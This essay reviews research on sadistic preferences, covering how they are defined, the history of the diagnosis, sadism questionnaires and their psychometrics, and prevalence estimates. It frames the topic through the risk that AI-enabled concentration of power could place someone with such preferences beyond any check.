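# How common and how stable sadistic preferences are, and what follows if AI concentrates power

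## What a sadistic preference is

Sadism is the wish for others to suffer, or the enjoyment of their suffering. The psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing introduced the term in the late nineteenth century for sexual pleasure in inflicting pain. Later writers extended it to nonsexual enjoyment, as Myers, Burket and Husted (2006) recount in *Sadistic Personality Disorder and Comorbid Mental Illness in Adolescent Psychiatric Inpatients*. Researchers long studied sadism mainly in offenders, especially sex offenders. More recently, psychologists have also studied "everyday sadism", a personality trait that varies by degree in the general population. Foulkes (2019), in the review *Sadism*, describes a continuum from people who enjoy embarrassing others to people who enjoy torture and murder.

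People who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence are also interested in sadistic preferences. If advanced AI let one person or a small group rule with nobody able to stop them, much would depend on what those people wanted, including whether they wanted anyone to suffer.

### Wanting suffering for its own sake

Someone has a sadistic preference if they want another being to suffer for the sake of the suffering or the pleasure it gives them, and not as a means to something else. "Being" here includes animals and would include digital minds, meaning possible future computer systems that can have experiences.

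Researchers disagree about whether sadism requires pleasure. Foulkes treats pleasure as the core of sadism and disagrees with psychologists who add a desire for power over others. She argues that every definition includes pleasure while only some include power, that enjoyment of cruelty distinguishes sadism from neighbouring traits, and that someone who hurts people to feel powerful may just be enjoying the power. Buhler's essay *Understanding Sadism* (2025) instead defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering, which a person can have without enjoying anything. Someone might badly want an enemy to suffer, work to bring it about, and feel only that things are now as they should be. The wider definition fits questions about power better, since victims are no better off if the person responsible takes no pleasure in their suffering.

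Behaviour that looks sadistic often has other sources. Buhler gives the example of a bullfighting spectator, who may feel nothing for the bull and enjoy an impressive performance. A spectator who would enjoy the fight just as much if the bull felt no pain is callous, meaning untroubled by others' suffering, whereas one who would be disappointed by the lack of pain has a sadistic preference. Callousness and sadism often occur together, and *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, a laboratory study of the startle reflex, treats callousness as a requirement for sadism. But a merely callous person has no reason to add suffering when they gain nothing from it.

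Instrumental cruelty is easier to distinguish from a sadistic preference. A robber who hits someone to get a wallet would rather get it without hitting anyone.

Spite means harming someone even though doing so also harms oneself. A man acts spitefully if he spends more on lawyers than a strip of land is worth, purely so that his neighbour can't have it. Spite in this sense depends on his own loss, whereas sadism depends on his motive, so one act can be both. Buhler's second essay, *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (2025), instead defines a spiteful agent as one with an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences. By that definition, the man is satisfied once his neighbour has lost the land, even if the neighbour doesn't care, whereas a sadist would need the neighbour to be upset. Most human spite probably mixes the two motives, as when someone eats more meat in front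 of a vegetarian to enjoy upsetting them. Buhler thinks the distinction is worth keeping because some spite may be useful. Being willing to hurt an aggressor even when it harms you too can stop others from bullying you.

Revenge is harm done in return for a real or perceived wrong. A man who publishes intimate photographs of a partner who left him is taking revenge. Evidence that Buhler quotes from a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues counts against deterrence as the usual motive for revenge. People who set a punishment focus more on whether it matches the offence than on whether it will prevent another, and players in economic games retaliate against partners they know they will never meet again. This suggests that people often want revenge for its own sake. It doesn't show whether they want the pain itself or something it represents, such as an admission of guilt. Someone who would be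 satisfied by a sincere apology probably didn't want suffering as such.

Retributivism is a moral view that someone can hold without enjoying another person's suffering. A judge may think a murderer deserves twenty years in prison, take no pleasure in saying so, and refuse to add another year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014, revised November 2026) sets out three principles: culpable wrongdoers deserve to suffer proportionate punishment; it is right or intrinsically good for a legitimate punisher to impose it, whatever other good it does; and nobody may punish people who don't deserve it or punish anyone more than is proportionate. Read literally, Buhler's definition also includes the judge, who values some suffering for its own sake. In practice, the principle of proportion separates the two positions, because a retributivist wants the punishment to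 end once the wrongdoer has received what they deserve. A person who wants it to continue, or who looks for an offence to justify it, has some other motive.

Consensual sexual sadism also needs separating, because it is common enough to distort any count. Foulkes cites a sample of 367 men aged 40 to 79, of whom 21.8% reported sexual fantasies about causing pain. Outside criminal cases, most such interest is expressed through BDSM (bondage, discipline, sadism and masochism), where, for instance, one partner whips another who has asked for it and can stop it. Erickson (2020), in *A Comparison of BDSM Sadism and Everyday Sadism in Multiple Adult Populations*, gave questionnaires to 532 practitioners and non-practitioners. The only difference between self-described BDSM sadists and other practitioners who take the active role was in enjoyment of physical harm, and it appeared only when the questions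 made consent explicit. Erickson concluded that most BDSM sadists are not everyday sadists, though those high in psychopathy might be. Russell (2023), in *Trait Sadism in BDSM Practitioners and Non-Practitioners*, found practitioners lower than others in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Both works are graduate theses, and Russell describes the results as exploratory, but their findings are consistent with each other.

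### Doing, watching, and choosing the victim

*Sadism and Personality Disorders* (Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer, 2023) distinguishes direct sadism, in which a person enjoys making others suffer, from vicarious sadism, in which a person enjoys suffering that someone else inflicts on others. Some researchers divide direct sadism into verbal and physical forms, such as enjoying humiliating people or enjoying hitting them. Vicarious sadism is harder to interpret because questionnaires often measure it through enjoyment of violent films, games and sports, and someone who loves gory films may be horrified by a real injury.

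Schadenfreude, pleasure at another's misfortune, is similar to vicarious sadism. Siamro and Jordan (2025), in *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, treat it as passive and contrast it with what they call affective sadism, the tendency to make a distressed person feel worse or spoil a happy person's mood. One of their questionnaire items for schadenfreude is about the fun of "fail" videos, and one for affective sadism is "I like to kick people when they're down". The correlation between the two ranged from 0.37 to 0.60 across their five samples (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so people who laugh at mishaps are somewhat more likely to torment others, though many never do. The distinction between doing and watching matters less for someone with a lot of power, because a ruler can order a torture session and watch the recording without touching anyone.

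Sadistic preferences also differ in whose suffering they seek. Buhler separates unconditional sadism, a desire for more suffering whatever the context, from sadism that depends on a belief, usually that the victims deserve it or belong to an enemy group. His examples of the conditional kind include the public tortures of ancient Rome and medieval Europe. The clearest cases of the unconditional kind are criminals who abduct strangers and torture them in secret, and he regards those as rare. A good deal of ordinary nastiness falls between these extremes, such as sending flashing images to people with epilepsy in the hope of causing a seizure.

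A preference for others' suffering can be unconditional ("I want people to suffer") or conditional ("I want those who wronged me to suffer"). The conditional kind is usually less alarming in a private citizen, but how many victims it covers depends entirely on who the person thinks has wronged them. That belief can spread from one rival to a family, a party or a people, and the wish for suffering spreads with it. Any estimate of the danger should therefore include conditional preferences but count them separately, because combining the two kinds would make would-be torturers seem far more common than they are. Leaving out conditional preferences would miss what was probably the motive of many in the crowd at a public execution.

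### Traits, states and the dark factor

A trait is a lasting disposition, and a state is how a person feels or acts at a given moment. Someone who has just been insulted, for example, may spend an hour wanting the insulter hurt and never want it again. Psychologists mostly measure sadism as a trait, often as part of the dark tetrad, which also includes narcissism (grandiosity and self-importance), Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate and exploit) and psychopathy (antisocial behaviour with little empathy). The four traits overlap. In two meta-analyses that Lobbestael and colleagues summarise, self-reported sadism correlated with psychopathy at 0.58, with Machiavellianism at 0.43 to 0.46 and with narcissism at 0.26 to 0.27.

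One explanation of the overlap is a dark factor, or D, a general tendency to pursue one's own ends at others' expense, which shows up as one dark trait or another. Its proponents argue that D alone predicts bad behaviour better than the separate traits do. Other researchers find that a model fits better with both a general antagonism factor and a specific factor for pleasure in hurting people. Sadism still predicts enjoyment of internet trolling after controlling for the other dark traits. The dispute matters here because a high D score mostly indicates selfishness, and a ruthlessly selfish ruler might cause enormous suffering as a by-product without wanting to cause more.

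### A diagnosis that did not last

In the 1980s, the American Psychiatric Association came close to making sadism a personality disorder when it revised the third edition of its Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). Early drafts of the revision, DSM-III-R, included a "self-defeating" personality disorder, and critics worried that abuse victims would be diagnosed while their abusers would not. Clinicians also argued that the existing categories did not account for some of the cruel people they saw. The association therefore listed sadistic personality disorder in an appendix, among proposals that needed more research.

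The diagnosis required a pervasive pattern of cruel, demeaning and aggressive behaviour, shown by at least four of eight signs. The behaviour had to be directed at more than one person and not be solely for sexual arousal. Taking pleasure in suffering was one of the eight signs, but it was not required. A father who used violence to dominate his wife, humiliated her in front of others, punished his children unusually harshly and got his way by frightening people would have qualified without enjoying any of it. Several researchers later argued that the pleasure criterion should be compulsory.

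Spitzer and colleagues (1991), in *Results of a survey of forensic psychiatrists*, wrote to all 1,390 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law. Only 279, a fifth, sent usable replies, and about half of these had at some time evaluated a person who fitted the description of sadistic personality disorder. Psychiatrists with a memorable case may have been more likely to reply, which would inflate that share. Most respondents with experience of the disorder found the diagnosis useful, and most also saw significant potential for its misuse in court.

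The main problem with the diagnosis was that it overlapped with other personality disorders. Myers and colleagues assessed 56 adolescent psychiatric inpatients and found the disorder, or traits of it, in 18, and 17 of them also met the criteria for another personality disorder. The best evidence that the disorder could occur alone came from a study of 235 men accused of child abuse, in which 12 met the criteria and ten of those 12 had no other personality disorder. DSM-IV still left the diagnosis out in 1994, on the grounds that it had too little evidence behind it and was too similar to antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder. Foulkes reports that there were also worries at the time that the label would expose prisoners to abuse by guards and let defendants plead illness as an excuse for cruelty.

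The decision settled whether sadism is a separate illness, not whether people have sadistic preferences. But it left researchers with no official diagnosis of non-sexual sadism to use in counting cases.

Diagnostic manuals still include sexual sadism, but they now distinguish more clearly between consensual and non-consensual behavior. The World Health Organization's older classification, ICD-10, had a category called sadomasochism. Its description, reproduced in *Proposals for Paraphilic Disorders in the International Classification of Diseases* (Krueger, Reed and colleagues, 2017), covers a preference for bondage, pain or humiliation and does not mention consent. ICD-11 removed that category and added "coercive sexual sadism disorder". *A brief unstructured literature review on the history of paraphilias* attributes the change to the wish to separate the disorder from consensual practice.

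### Why the answers matter for policy

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists three possible sources: side effects of large projects, natural processes that nobody intervenes in, and deliberate harm by those who control great resources. Sadistic preferences fall under deliberate harm. According to the guide, the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, and Buhler thinks it very unlikely, by default, that anyone would create suffering on that scale out of sadism.

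Someone with such a preference would need something close to unchecked power to do that kind of damage. Unchecked power is power that no court, voter, rival, subordinate or machine can refuse, limit or remove. Past tyrants fell short of it because they depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Obedient AI systems could remove that dependence by doing those jobs.

How much to worry depends on how many people have a sadistic preference, whether it lasts, and what happens when nothing restrains it.

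Even a low percentage matters more than it seems to, because power changes hands. If, for illustration, one adult in a hundred had a strong preference of this kind and absolute power fell to people at random, any single ruler would have a 1% chance of having it. The chance that at least one of ten successive rulers had it would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Real rulers do not come to power at random, and the way they are selected could make the real chance higher or lower.

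Which precautions could work depends on whether the preference lasts. If sadism is a rare and fixed trait, it might be enough to identify a few people and keep them away from great power. If circumstances bring it out in many people, there is no such group to exclude, and everyone's power needs limits, including that of people with spotless records. Sadism could also be stable but so common that screening would have to exclude a large part of the population. Or it could be rare at any one moment, yet almost anybody could develop it under the wrong conditions.

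Both views can be partly right, since some people may need much less provocation than others. Limits on power give some protection in either case, but they also restrict decent rulers, so it matters how much protection screening could provide. A test before someone takes office can find only a preference that already exists, not one that holding office later produces.

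## How questionnaires measure sadism

Psychologists usually measure sadism by having people rate statements about themselves. A participant reads a statement such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt" and picks a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average of these ratings is the person's sadism score. Most estimates of how common sadism is, and of how long it lasts, depend on scores like this, so the choice of statements matters a lot.

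### The main scales

O'Meara, Davies and Hammond introduced the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale (SSIS) in *The Psychometric Properties and Utility of the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale (SSIS)* (2011). The SSIS yields one overall score, while the Varieties of Sadistic Tendencies (VAST) yields separate scores for direct and vicarious sadism. The VAST's successor, the Comprehensive Assessment of Sadistic Tendencies (CAST), also splits direct sadism into verbal and physical forms.

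In *The Assessment of Sadistic Personality* (2017), Plouffe, Saklofske and Smith tried 20 statements on 199 students, cut them to nine and gave the shorter version to another 202. The resulting questionnaire, the Assessment of Sadistic Personality (ASP), covers subjugating people, enjoying cruelty and lacking empathy. The Short Dark Tetrad (SD4), which Paulhus and colleagues describe in *Screening for Dark Personalities*, measures all four dark traits with seven statements each.

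The table gives reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest, and close to 0 when answers to different statements are unrelated. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The figures come from two student samples in *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* and a survey of 504 students in *Articulating the Heart of Darkness* (Lasko, 2021).

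| Scale | Statements | Answers | Sample statement | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIS | 10 | Five-point agreement, or "like me"/"unlike me" | "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment" | 0.75 to 0.88 with five options, 0.58 with two |
| VAST | 16 | Five-point agreement | "I enjoy mocking losers to their face" | 0.81 overall (direct 0.64, vicarious 0.80) |
| CAST | 18 | Seven-point agreement | "I enjoy making jokes at the expense of others" | 0.62 to 0.80, depending on the subscale |
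| ASP | 9 | Five-point agreement | "Being mean to others can be exciting" | 0.68 to 0.88 for the subscales of the 20-statement version |
| SD4 | 7 on sadism, 28 in all | Five-point agreement | "I know how to hurt someone with words alone" | 0.72 to 0.87 across the four traits |

Lasko's students answered the CAST on a five-point scale, so its usual seven-point version may have a somewhat higher alpha. The low alpha for the SSIS comes from a version that didn't distinguish slight from strong agreement. A high alpha shows only that answers to the statements are correlated, not that the statements measure sadism.

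*A Test of Three Sadism Measures* compared the SSIS, VAST and ASP in 443 people from the general population. All three were reliable, and they were more precise for people with above-average scores. They are therefore better at distinguishing fairly cruel people from very cruel ones than kind people from average ones, which helps in identifying people who might be dangerous. But the sample probably included nobody like a habitual torturer, so the measures may be less precise for people that extreme.

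### What goes into a score

Liking realistic blood in video games and enjoying hurting people can count towards the same sadism score. Suppose two people fill in the CAST, with answers scored from 1 to 7. One loves gory films and cage fighting, gives the highest-scoring answer to all seven vicarious statements and the lowest to the other eleven, and gets 7 × 7 + 11 × 1 = 60. The other can't stand violent entertainment and gives the lowest-scoring answer to the vicarious statements, but strongly agrees with all five physical statements, including "I enjoy tormenting people", and averages 3 on the six verbal ones, which gives 7 × 1 + 5 × 7 + 6 × 3 = 60. The CAST's subscale scores would tell these two people apart, but the SD4 has only one sadism score, and most of the statements it is based on are about watching violence.

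Some evidence suggests that enjoying violent entertainment is different from enjoying cruelty. In *A Test of Three Sadism Measures*, the SSIS and ASP overlapped heavily, while vicarious sadism was distinct from both. Direct sadism also helped predict favourable attitudes towards dangerous social groups after the researchers accounted for the other dark traits, but vicarious sadism did not. When other researchers tested the SD4 on 604 internet users, the intended four-factor model fitted the answers poorly. A five-factor model with "violent voyeurism" and "indirect sadism" as separate factors fitted better.

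People can also agree with many of the statements for non-sadistic reasons. Foulkes points to the SSIS statement "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people", which is mainly about anger, and to the SD4 statement about hurting people with words, which almost anyone could truthfully agree with. Many people whose partners have asked to be hurt during sex would agree with the CAST statement "I enjoy hurting my partner during sex (or pretending to)". One statement in the longer ASP is about stealing without regard for the consequences.

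Researchers still disagree about the place of power in these scales. A handbook chapter from November 2025, *Sadism: the Dark Tetrad*, defines everyday sadism as cruelty "for pleasure or subjugation", and the ASP's statements about control fit that definition. Paulhus and colleagues were sceptical. They added ten statements about dominance and nurturance to their first survey and found that sadism was associated with low nurturance but unrelated to dominance. However, dominance in their sense covers status, achievement and respect, and a person could care little about these and still enjoy having somebody at their mercy.

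Almost no statement in the questionnaires distinguishes wanting someone to suffer from enjoying their suffering, so someone who wants an enemy to suffer but expects no pleasure from it could get a low score. The SSIS, CAST and ASP also include no statement about whether the victim deserved to suffer, so their scores can't distinguish conditional from unconditional sadism.

### Scores without a cut-off

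None of these scales has a validated cut-off that separates sadists from everybody else, and everyday sadism has no accepted diagnosis to compare scores with. The Severe Sexual Sadism Scale, used in forensic work, has both. It consists of 11 yes-or-no questions about an offence, such as whether the offender humiliated the victim, and Foulkes reports that four or more positive answers reliably correspond to a clinical diagnosis in Austrian, German and American samples.

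A score of 3 on the SSIS therefore means stronger agreement than a score of 2, and little more. A researcher can say that someone is in the top fifth of a sample, but every sample has a top fifth, even one in which nobody is very sadistic. *Screening for Dark Personalities* uses the word "sadists" for convenience and notes that this doesn't imply a distinct category of people.

Scores on different scales aren't interchangeable either. In the first of the two startle samples, 160 students averaged 2.39 on the SD4's sadism statements and 1.60 on the SSIS, though both used five-point answers. The same students answered both scales, and they scored higher on the SD4 because its statements are milder and people agree with them more readily.

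Comparisons between groups can mislead for a similar reason. Men scored about one standard deviation higher than women on SD4 sadism, a large gap for personality research. In *A psychometric investigation of the Assessment of Sadistic Personality*, Plouffe, Smith and Saklofske gave the ASP to 638 Canadian students and did not find scalar invariance. Scalar invariance means that men and women with the same underlying level of sadism give the same answers on average. Without it, some of the gap between men's and women's ASP scores could come from differences in how they respond to particular statements, rather than from differences in sadism.

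### Is sadism separate from psychopathy?

Psychopathy is the trait most easily confused with sadism. Scores on the two traits correlate at 0.58, so they share about a third of their variation (0.58² ≈ 0.34). That probably understates the overlap, since random error in either questionnaire lowers the correlation. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were 0.8, the corrected correlation would be 0.58 / √(0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.73.

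The overlap varies a good deal with the method. Lobbestael and colleagues report correlations from 0.21 to 0.78 in non-clinical studies, depending on the questionnaires. They also describe a meta-analysis of 19 forensic samples (5,161 patients) in which the correlation was only 0.24. In nearly all of those samples, researchers judged sadism from clinical diagnoses or features of the crime. Some of the higher overlap in surveys may come from asking the same person similar questions twice, but the forensic studies mostly measured sexual sadism, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

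The four dark traits also correlated less strongly among younger people in Paulhus and colleagues' online sample. The median correlation was 0.45 for everyone, 0.35 for people under 30 and 0.27 for people under 25. Their explanation is that malevolence of every kind declines with age, which makes the traits correlate more strongly in a sample of mixed ages.

The strongest evidence against treating sadism as a trait separate from psychopathy comes from Blötner and Mokros (2023). They gave large community samples several questionnaires on both traits and compared a model with one factor to a model with a separate factor for each trait. The models fitted almost equally well. The two traits also had similar correlations with hostility, impulsivity, empathy and other characteristics, so Blötner and Mokros preferred the simpler model. Blötner, Spormann and colleagues (2024) repeated and extended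 the study with samples of 1,076 and 507. They describe the problem as a "jangle fallacy", the mistake of assuming that two things differ because they have different names. The open-science group FORRT lists the repeat as a successful replication in its entry for the 2023 paper, *The next distinction without a difference*.

Other analyses favour separating sadism from psychopathy. In a survey of 615 university students, the best-fitting solution had six factors: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy, and physical, verbal and vicarious sadism. Lasko pooled statements from the SSIS, ASP and CAST and found four kinds of sadism, all fairly weakly correlated with psychopathy. One factor consisted of ASP statements about humiliating and controlling people, another was mainly about physical harm, and the other two were verbal and vicarious sadism. The exact number of kinds is doubtful, because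 the fourth factor only just passed the usual threshold for keeping it and four-fifths of the students were women aged 18 to 21.

A compromise is the bifactor model, which fitted better than the alternatives in a 2019 study by Anderson and Marcus. It treats each answer as the sum of a general and a specific part:

answer = *a* × antagonism + *b* × pleasure in harm + error

Here *a* and *b* show how strongly a statement reflects each factor. Someone can agree that they push people around because they are antagonistic in general, enjoy hurting people, or both. The model fits the definition of a sadistic preference well because it separates pleasure in harm from general antagonism.

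Some of the disagreement probably comes from the questionnaires rather than from the people answering them. The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, which Lasko used, includes the statement "I've injured people to see them in pain", which is as close to sadism as anything in the sadism scales. The longer ASP includes a statement about tormenting people without remorse, and lack of remorse is a standard sign of psychopathy. Because the psychopathy and sadism questionnaires overlap in this way, a high correlation between their scores is to be expected.

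Results from offenders fit that interpretation. Mokros, Osterheider and colleagues (2011), in *Psychopathy and Sexual Sadism*, studied 100 male forensic patients, all sex offenders, using indicators of psychopathic and sadistic disorders. Two factors fitted the data better than one. Half of the patients were sadists, far more than in any ordinary sample, which may have made the two factors easier to tell apart. Mokros also worked on the later studies that found a single factor in questionnaires.

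To reduce the overlap, the SD4's developers started with 48 statements and dropped those about physical cruelty, such as "I like to hurt people", because they were associated with psychopathy as well as sadism. The statements they kept were mostly vicarious. This made the traits easier to separate, but it removed the statements that most directly described wanting to hurt people. The SSIS or the CAST's physical subscale is therefore a better guide to sadistic preferences, even though both overlap more with psychopathy.

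In *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019) take the argument for combining traits further by treating sadism and psychopathy as forms of the dark factor, D. They used answers from more than 165,000 people to build three questionnaires that measure D, with 70, 35 and 16 statements.

Moshagen and colleagues define D so that people high in it may disregard harm to others, accept it or maliciously provoke it. Someone who merely disregards harm can therefore have the same D score as someone who seeks it out. The researchers suggest that sadism stands out because the harm itself is rewarding.

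### Concealment and self-deception

Lobbestael and colleagues think people probably understate their sadism because they want to look good, and regard this as a major threat to the validity of self-reports. To soften the presentation, Paulhus and colleagues put the heading "mean" above the sadism statements in one student sample. Average scores hardly differed from those of an earlier student sample without the heading. But neither group had much to lose by being honest, so the result may not apply to someone who wants a job or a shorter prison sentence.

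Among sex offenders, the problem is bad enough that researchers don't rely on self-reports and instead look at the offence itself, seized material or physical arousal. These methods also require judgement. Foulkes describes a study in which specialists read accounts of criminals and often disagreed about which were sexual sadists, and other critics point out that anger can produce some of the same behaviour as sadism.

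Self-deception is harder to deal with than lying. A manager who ridicules his staff may think of it as banter, and a guard who enjoys beating prisoners may believe he enjoys seeing justice done. Both could honestly disagree with "I enjoy hurting people", and a promise of anonymity wouldn't change their answers. Statements about specific acts avoid some of this problem, such as "I have purposely tricked someone and laughed when they looked foolish" from the CAST, though people who play harmless pranks could also agree with it.

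Careless and joking answers push scores the other way. Moshagen and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, averaged less than two seconds per statement or always picked the same answer. These exclusions matter most for rare preferences. Suppose that 1 person in 100 enjoys tormenting people and admits it, and that 2% of the rest agree with the statement as a joke or without reading it. Out of 10,000 people, 100 would agree truthfully and 198 falsely, so about two-thirds of those who agreed would be false positives. It is therefore unclear whether surveys that use extreme statements find too few sadists or too many.

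### Ratings by others and bodily measures

A person's friends, relatives and colleagues have less reason to flatter him than he does himself, and they see how he behaves in everyday life. There is little evidence on how well they can judge sadism. The closest evidence Foulkes cites is a 2018 study by Rogers and colleagues, in which pairs of people had unstructured conversations. Those with higher sadism scores made worse first impressions, even after accounting for the other dark tetrad traits. Paulhus and colleagues found that students with high sadism scores themselves reported more trouble getting on with other people.

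However, acquaintances can form a bad impression of someone without recognising that he is cruel, and they can't see his private fantasies. The ratings also depend on which acquaintances a researcher asks. Someone who is charming to his equals and cruel to people who can't answer back would get good ratings from his friends. His subordinates would probably rate him more accurately, if they felt safe enough to be honest.

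Bodily reactions are harder to fake than questionnaire answers. In the two studies reported in *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* (2023), Buckels and colleagues placed electrodes below students' right eyes to record how strongly they blinked when startled by a sudden noise or, in the first study, sometimes a puff of air. Most people startle more when looking at something unpleasant. This increase should be smaller in a person who finds suffering pleasant or isn't bothered by it.

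In the first study, of 160 students, those with higher SD4 sadism scores startled less overall (a correlation of −0.27). But men startled less than women and scored much higher on sadism, and the association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for gender. Unpleasant pictures didn't increase startle in that study, so it couldn't test the more interesting prediction.

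In the second study, the researchers showed 244 students pictures in series of eight that became steadily more unpleasant, became steadily more pleasant or stayed neutral, and played the noise during the last picture. This time, unpleasant pictures did increase startle, and the increase was smaller in students with higher scores on the VAST (−0.21) and the SSIS (−0.17). Both associations remained after accounting for gender. When the researchers considered direct and vicarious sadism together, only direct sadism was independently associated with a smaller increase. SD4 sadism had almost no association with the increase (−0.06), which the researchers attributed to the SD4's milder statements. These results give some independent support to the view that enjoying gore and enjoying cruelty are different.

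The startle results don't show that anybody felt pleasure. Callousness had about the same association with startle as sadism did (−0.20), and when the researchers entered all four SD4 traits together, only psychopathy predicted a smaller increase in startle. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people, far too little to identify an individual sadist.

Brain scans have similar problems and much smaller samples. Foulkes describes a study of 15 sex offenders, eight of whom were above the cut-off for severe sexual sadism. Those eight showed more activity in the amygdala than the other seven when they looked at pictures of people in pain. In another study, prisoners with psychopathy showed activity in parts of the brain's reward system while looking at such pictures. Foulkes warns that this activity can't prove enjoyment, because these regions have other functions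 as well. She suggests comparing the scans with participants' own reports of enjoyment, which would again depend on honest answers.

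## How many people report sadistic preferences

Estimates of how many people have a sadistic preference range from about 2% to more than 20%. The surveys use different thresholds and ask about different things, such as sexual pleasure, revenge, or hurting somebody the respondent dislikes. In the largest survey described below, counting only people who "strongly agree" with a statement about wanting others to suffer, instead of everyone who agrees, cuts the estimate by more than half.

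### Where the common figures come from

Lobbestael and colleagues report that around 7% of students show subclinical sadism, meaning sadism too mild for a diagnosis. They cite a paper on sadism among Irish students that O'Meara, Davies and Barnes-Holmes gave at a forensic psychology conference in Leicester in March 2004. O'Meara and Davies published the SSIS seven years later, so the 7% probably doesn't come from the final version of that scale. Lobbestael and colleagues don't give the question or threshold behind the figure, which makes it hard to compare with other estimates.

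In *'I consider myself sadistic'*, Davies (2007) later analysed how a group of Irish undergraduates endorsed sadism. If the 7% rests on a statement like the one in that title, it counts people who apply the word to themselves. That could include a student who likes cruel jokes and miss one who torments his flatmate but doesn't think of himself as sadistic.

Lobbestael and colleagues also report that an estimated 2% to 5% of people get sexual gratification from inflicting pain. They cite Hunt's 1974 book on sexual behaviour in the 1970s, a 1980 study of men's erotic fantasies by Crépault and Couture, and a 1985 study of fantasy themes by Arndt, Foehl and Good. Two of the three are about fantasies, which many people have no wish to carry out. All three are more than forty years old, and people may have been less willing then to tell a researcher about their sex lives.

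In *Sadism*, Foulkes cites a newer survey of 1,040 men and women aged 18 to 64, of whom 5.5% had engaged in sadistic sexual behaviour at least once. That is about a quarter of the 21.8% who reported sadistic fantasies in the other sample she cites, which was of older men. In the newer survey, 23.8% had engaged in masochistic behaviour, so willing partners were not scarce. Most sexual sadism outside criminal cases is consensual, so these figures are a poor guide to how many people want somebody to suffer against their will.

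### The dark factor survey

The largest public dataset on the dark factor, which a team led by Moshagen released in 2024, contains answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. They completed the 16-statement version of the questionnaire, choosing one of five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" for each statement. One statement was about wanting to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. 6.4% strongly agreed and another 10.3% agreed, or 16.7% in all.

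The dark factor survey also includes a statement about being willing to take a punch if it meant that someone the respondent disliked would receive two. Just over a fifth of respondents agreed. The statement comes from a spitefulness scale in *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, by Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues, who tried 31 statements on 946 students, kept the best 17, and checked the scale on a national sample of 297 adults.

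Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, asks about revenge instead. Respondents rate the statement "I take revenge if I suffer a serious wrong" from 1 (not true at all) to 7 (totally true). In 2021, about 12% chose 5, 6 or 7.

| What people reported | Sample | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclinical sadism | Irish students, 2004 | Not given by Lobbestael and colleagues | About 7% |
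| Sexual gratification from inflicting pain | Three works, 1974 to 1985 | Not given by Lobbestael and colleagues | 2% to 5% |
| Sadistic sexual behaviour | 1,040 adults aged 18 to 64 | At least once | 5.5% |
| Wanting to make some people suffer, even at the price of hell | Dark factor survey, over 37,000 people | Agree or strongly agree | 16.7% (6.4% strongly) |
| Willingness to take a punch so that a disliked person gets two | Dark factor survey | Agree or strongly agree | 21.1% (7.7% strongly) |
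| Hurting people would not make them very uncomfortable | Dark factor survey | Disagree or strongly disagree with the opposite | 11.8% (3.6% strongly) |
| Not finding it hard to see someone suffering | Dark factor survey | Disagree or strongly disagree with the opposite | 11.4% (3.8% strongly) |
| Taking revenge for a serious wrong | German Socio-Economic Panel, 2021 | 5, 6 or 7 out of 7 | About 12% |

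The dark factor percentages are raw counts, without any weighting to match each country's population.

The two statements about discomfort measure callousness, although the questionnaire's developers took "Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable" from a sadism scale. A person who disagrees with that statement may have no wish to hurt anyone. Someone who would be fairly uncomfortable could also honestly disagree, because of the word "very".

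The punch statement describes spite exactly, but the harm is small and the target is only somebody the respondent doesn't like. Some people may have pictured a fight that they would win by two punches to one. The statement is a fair test of whether people will accept some harm to themselves to inflict more on someone else, but agreeing with it is poor evidence that they would enjoy seeing anyone badly hurt.

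Agreeing with one dark statement is also much more common than giving dark answers throughout. Of the more than two million people who have taken the questionnaire on the researchers' website, only about 3% average 4 or more out of 5. A person who agreed with every dark statement and disagreed with every kind one would average 4. This score measures general selfishness and malice, not sadism in particular.

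### Hatred of particular people

Agreement with the statement about hell probably has more to do with hatred of particular people than with sadism. The statement refers to "some people", and many respondents will think of someone specific, such as a violent stepfather, a man who raped a friend or a president who started a war. The mention of hell also suggests that the person deserves to suffer, since religions that teach hell describe it as a place for wrongdoers. A woman who agrees because of her stepfather may be gentle with everybody else and feel sick at the sight of a stranger in pain.

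Agreeing with the statement means accepting damnation, which adds to the problem. Someone who hates an enemy enough may accept damnation to see him suffer, or at least like the idea of accepting it. Someone who finds other people's pain amusing has no reason to go that far, because he can see plenty of pain without being damned. The statement may therefore miss some people who enjoy others' suffering in general and pick out many who don't. Accepting damnation also means much more to a believer, for whom hell is the worst thing that could happen, than to an atheist, who takes it as a figure of speech.

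Another reason for caution is that Moshagen and colleagues never intended the hell statement as a count of sadists. To build the questionnaire, they started with scales for 12 dark traits and selected the statements that best reflected the dark factor. They chose the hell statement because it goes together with selfishness and malice in general. Only three statements in the 16-statement version come from sadism scales, and agreeing with any of those three counts against sadism, so the hell statement must come from a scale for some other trait.

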